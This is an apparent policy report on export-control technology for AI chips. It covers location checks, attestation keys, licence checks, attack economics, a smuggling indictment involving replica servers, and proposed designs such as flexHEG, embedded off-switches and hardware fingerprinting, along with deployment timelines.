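The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is generally available. The customer installs a program on each server to send data to Nvidia. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, Nvidia also uses remote attestation, daily or on demand, to check the chip and its firmware. This check does not cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia would have less assurance about data from those chips, because the customer controls the server that runs the program.

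The software is no longer optional for cloud providers outside the United States. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person. If one of these providers stops sending data, Nvidia has grounds to ask why. The requirement is less effective against a shell company that buys chips through a reseller and never presents itself as a cloud provider.

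### Chips that do not answer

Even if owners cannot fake a fast reply from a chip, they can stop it from replying at all. Chips also go silent for innocent reasons, such as a misconfigured firewall, so silence justifies investigation but doesn't prove that a chip was diverted.

The more often chips go silent for innocent reasons, the weaker silence is as evidence of smuggling. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 500 of 100,000 exported chips and that all 500 are silent. If 2 per cent of the remaining chips are silent for ordinary reasons, there would be about 2,490 silent chips, of which only about one in five had been diverted. Investigating those chips would be far easier than searching for all 100,000, but silence alone would not justify punishing every owner of a silent chip.

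Regulators can shorten the list by requiring owners to report resales, repairs and retirements to the registry. IAPS also recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, since network faults and most attacks on landmarks end within that time. Patterns across many chips are more useful than single cases, because broken parts are unlikely to be the reason if, for example, 2,000 chips from one purchase stop responding in the same week.

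The same caution applies to automatic penalties. IAPS suggests that chips could eventually slow down or stop after failed checks, but only once thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. If landmarks were as sparse as in the Osaka example, a strict limit would shut down honest customers' chips in Tokyo. An investigator can instead ask the owner to reconnect the chip or produce it for inspection.

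## Can keys and licences survive an owner with physical access?

Location replies and remote attestation can be trusted only while the chip's attestation key stays secret, because any device with a copy of the key can impersonate the chip. Operating licences also need the circuits that check them to keep working while the owner is free to probe and modify the chip.

### How well today's chips protect their keys

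James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. The key is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, although the article adds that this may not deter a motivated attacker.

Nvidia's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* says that confidential computing, the company's name for its secure-enclave features, should withstand basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between a chip and the rest of the server. It lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Nvidia therefore did not design the product to resist a well-equipped laboratory, and a regulator cannot treat the product as evidence that the key would survive one. The exclusion does not mean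 that anyone has extracted a key from one of these chips.

O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and other equipment used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, but that smaller circuits and more layers make the security features harder to find.

The server's main processor has its own enclave and attestation keys, and Nvidia's confidential computing relies on them. In 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors, including some Intel attestation keys that could also be used to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. AMD and Intel replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves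 are supposed to address.

Those keys came from the server processors, not an Nvidia chip, so the result does not show that an owner can copy the key that would sign location replies. It is a bigger problem for workload attestation, where the verifier has to trust both the server processor and the Nvidia chip. A verifier could accept a false statement that a training run took place inside an enclave. The researchers recommend software changes, but these would probably be expensive.

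Outsiders also find it hard to check Nvidia's own enclave, because Nvidia has not documented important parts of it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to infer much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and the traffic between processors. They found that the system encrypts most of the data but exposes some information about the messages.

The enclave now covers more chips than it used to. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet support work spread over several chips, but Nvidia's August 2025 paper had already described groups of up to eight. Nvidia now offers it for whole racks of its Vera Rubin generation, according to *Confidential AI Solutions*. Attestation can therefore cover larger training runs, but this does not make any single key harder to extract.

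### How a chip checks its licence

An operating licence uses a different key from the one that signs location replies. The issuer signs the chip's identity and the expiry terms with a private key that never leaves the issuer's control, and the owner passes the licence to the chip. The security module checks the licence with the issuer's public key, and the chip runs or stops depending on the result.

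An owner who read out everything stored in the chip would find the chip's private key and the issuer's public key. Neither key can sign a licence, so copying them would not let anyone forge one, even for that chip.

A copied key could still do indirect harm. If the issuer renews licences based on location replies alone, someone with the key could send a false reply and get the issuer to sign a genuine renewal for a diverted chip. Renewal decisions also need other evidence, such as inspections or registry records.

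The issuer's private key is a much more valuable target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends that several independent parties must cooperate to use it, and that different batches of chips should accept licences signed with different keys. A thief who obtained one key could then license only one batch.

An owner who bypasses a chip's licence check does not need a key. The bypass works only on that chip, unless it exploits a flaw that other chips share.

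If the owner can't bypass the licence check, the length of the licence limits how long a diverted chip keeps working. Suppose licences last 30 days and the issuer decides to refuse further renewals. A chip that renewed just before that decision can run for another 30 days. If the decision falls at a random point in the term, the chip runs for 15 more days on average.

Faster detection would help far more than shorter licences, because the countdown starts when the issuer acts, which may be long after the diversion. If investigators took 180 days to discover that a chip had moved, the chip would run for about 195 days in total. Seven-day licences would cut that to about 184 days, but each chip would need 52 renewals a year instead of 12.

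### Why the number of chips matters

An attacker pays some costs once, such as buying equipment and studying the design, and others for every chip. The average is:

**average cost per chip = fixed cost ÷ number of chips + cost per chip**

In this invented example, a physical attack and a software attack each have a fixed cost of $5 million. The physical attack costs another $10,000 per chip, while the software flaw costs nothing to reuse.

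| Number of chips | Physical work, average per chip | Copyable software flaw, average per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $10,050 | $50 |

Physical work costs at least $10,000 a chip, however many chips the attacker has. The cost per chip of a software flaw falls as the attacker uses it on more chips, and would be about $11 if the flaw worked on the 450,000 smuggled chips in the estimate that Tavenner cites.

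CAIS Action Fund's figures imply that a smuggled chip is worth roughly $36,000 to $50,000. On the invented numbers, physical work would be too expensive for a smuggler with 100 chips but worthwhile for one with 1,000. A breakable defence can still stop smuggling for profit if breaking it costs more per chip than the chip is worth, or if the attempt is likely to ruin the chip.

Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. That depends on the cost per chip, which Ansari does not measure, and on how much the state values computing power, which may be well above the market price. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because a hidden weakness would spread through a whole production run. Like a software flaw, it would cost almost nothing per chip. Petrie proposes auditing the final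 design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

Defenders can also make attackers repeat the upfront work of developing an attack. A firmware update can fix a software flaw, and a new generation of chips can remove a hardware flaw. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design within a generation, so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of the chips.

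### Inspections and dummy servers

Tamper-evident hardware is the least ambitious physical defence, but useful only if inspectors see the real hardware. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and many of them went on to China.

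The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. They also allegedly moved serial-number labels onto some of the replicas and reused those for a Commerce Department inspection. These are accusations in an indictment, not findings by a court.

To find such replicas, inspectors would have to do more than count boxes and read labels. They could choose servers at random, have the owner switch them on, and send each chip a new challenge to sign. A non-working replica could not reply. If inspectors suspected that another device was answering with a copied key, they would also have to open the server and examine the chip and its seals.

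The alleged preparations took place before the inspection, which is the risk that Rehman sees in the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits.

### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

A stronger defence would erase the key when someone tries to reach it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction, sign statements about them and, if the rules require it, block the chip.

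If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the system wipes its secrets, including the key that signs its statements, so the chip can no longer prove its identity. The system could also disable the chip permanently. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which partly answers the objection to kill switches. The design would be open source, so that rival governments could examine it instead of trusting the manufacturer.

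Some commercial devices for storing keys erase them when they detect tampering. AI chips are harder to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without letting an attacker in. Enclosing the hardware also makes maintenance harder because technicians cannot reach it.

False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip, few customers would accept the system.

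Nobody has yet built a complete flexHEG system for a leading AI chip. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes tests of one possible response to tampering, physically destroying the processor, on an older Nvidia P100. Some arrangements destroyed the processor, while others left it intact or had no clear effect. Safety rules and permit requirements would also hinder its use. The tests did not address whether sensors can reliably tell an attack from a fault.

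Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari points out that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that the published work does not address how much the processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.

### Thousands of licence checks on one chip

Embedded off-switches avoid having one component whose failure frees the whole chip. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block makes its own licence check:

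1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In the main design, the blocks store only the issuer's public key, so there is no secret to extract. The main adversary Petrie considers is a covert project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The design also aims to address the harder case of a state working openly.

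Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari thinks this allowance is too small once designers add protection against physical attacks.

Thousands of blocks also help less if they all share a flaw, because an attacker who found a logical error in one could exploit it in the rest. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

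Operators would also risk delays after a power cut, because allowances start at zero whenever a chip is switched on and a data centre would need new licences before it could resume work. The random numbers in the main design do not identify the chip that produced them, so the issuer would still need another way to prove a chip's identity and tell a permitted chip from a diverted one.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

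Hardware fingerprints could identify a chip without a stored key. Tee and Happel tested a method in which a chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. The verifier chooses a new starting number for each test, which changes the pattern, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

The test used 24 rented H200 chips and two starting numbers, with ten runs for each combination of chip and number, or 480 runs in total. Eight runs from each set of ten served as a stored reference, and the other two were tested for a match. A single run identified the correct chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 per cent.

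A regulator would need to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips. Tee and Happel did not test whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, are moved or run at different temperatures, or show that an attacker could not simulate a chip's response. They suggest developing many fingerprinting methods and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had defeated the known methods could not be sure of passing the next test.

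The method's running time also makes it hard to use for location checks, which measure differences of milliseconds. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 per cent variation, or 29 ms, would make the chip's distance uncertain by about 2,900 km at fibre speed. For now, the method is better suited to confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than to replacing the signature in a ping.

The verifier also has to record reference fingerprints in advance. A weekly check for five years would need 260 starting numbers. With eight runs for each, recording the fingerprints would take about 100 minutes per chip, which is feasible in a factory but adds a step to production.

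### How long deployment would take

Regulators could begin with the keys, firmware checks and attestation that Nvidia already ships. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that location features using the existing keys could take as little as six months. Fingerprinting has been tested only in a small experiment. Embedded off-switches and flexHEG exist only as designs, and major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years.

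Petrie and colleagues expect that very strong physical security for flexHEG could take several years. Even a simpler redesign that began now would not produce chips until about 2029. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that new chips would take four years to spread, which would put wide coverage in 2032 or 2033.

Chips already sold are harder to cover because no update can add security blocks or a sealed enclosure to them. Firmware could add a simpler licence check, which Petrie has proposed as the fastest route. He acknowledges that a sophisticated physical attack could target its single points of failure. The owner must also install the update. Honest customers may do so to keep their warranty or their access to new chips, but someone holding a smuggled chip has good reason to refuse.

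Seals and cameras can protect older chips at sites that cooperate. Fingerprints could also work on these chips, provided the regulator can first confirm that it is registering the genuine chip.

Older chips will matter less as the total supply grows. Petrie cites research finding that the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, the chips in use today would provide at most an eighth of the total after 30 months. But if manufacturers kept selling chips without the new protections for those 30 months, the computing power outside the controls would be eight times as large as it is today.
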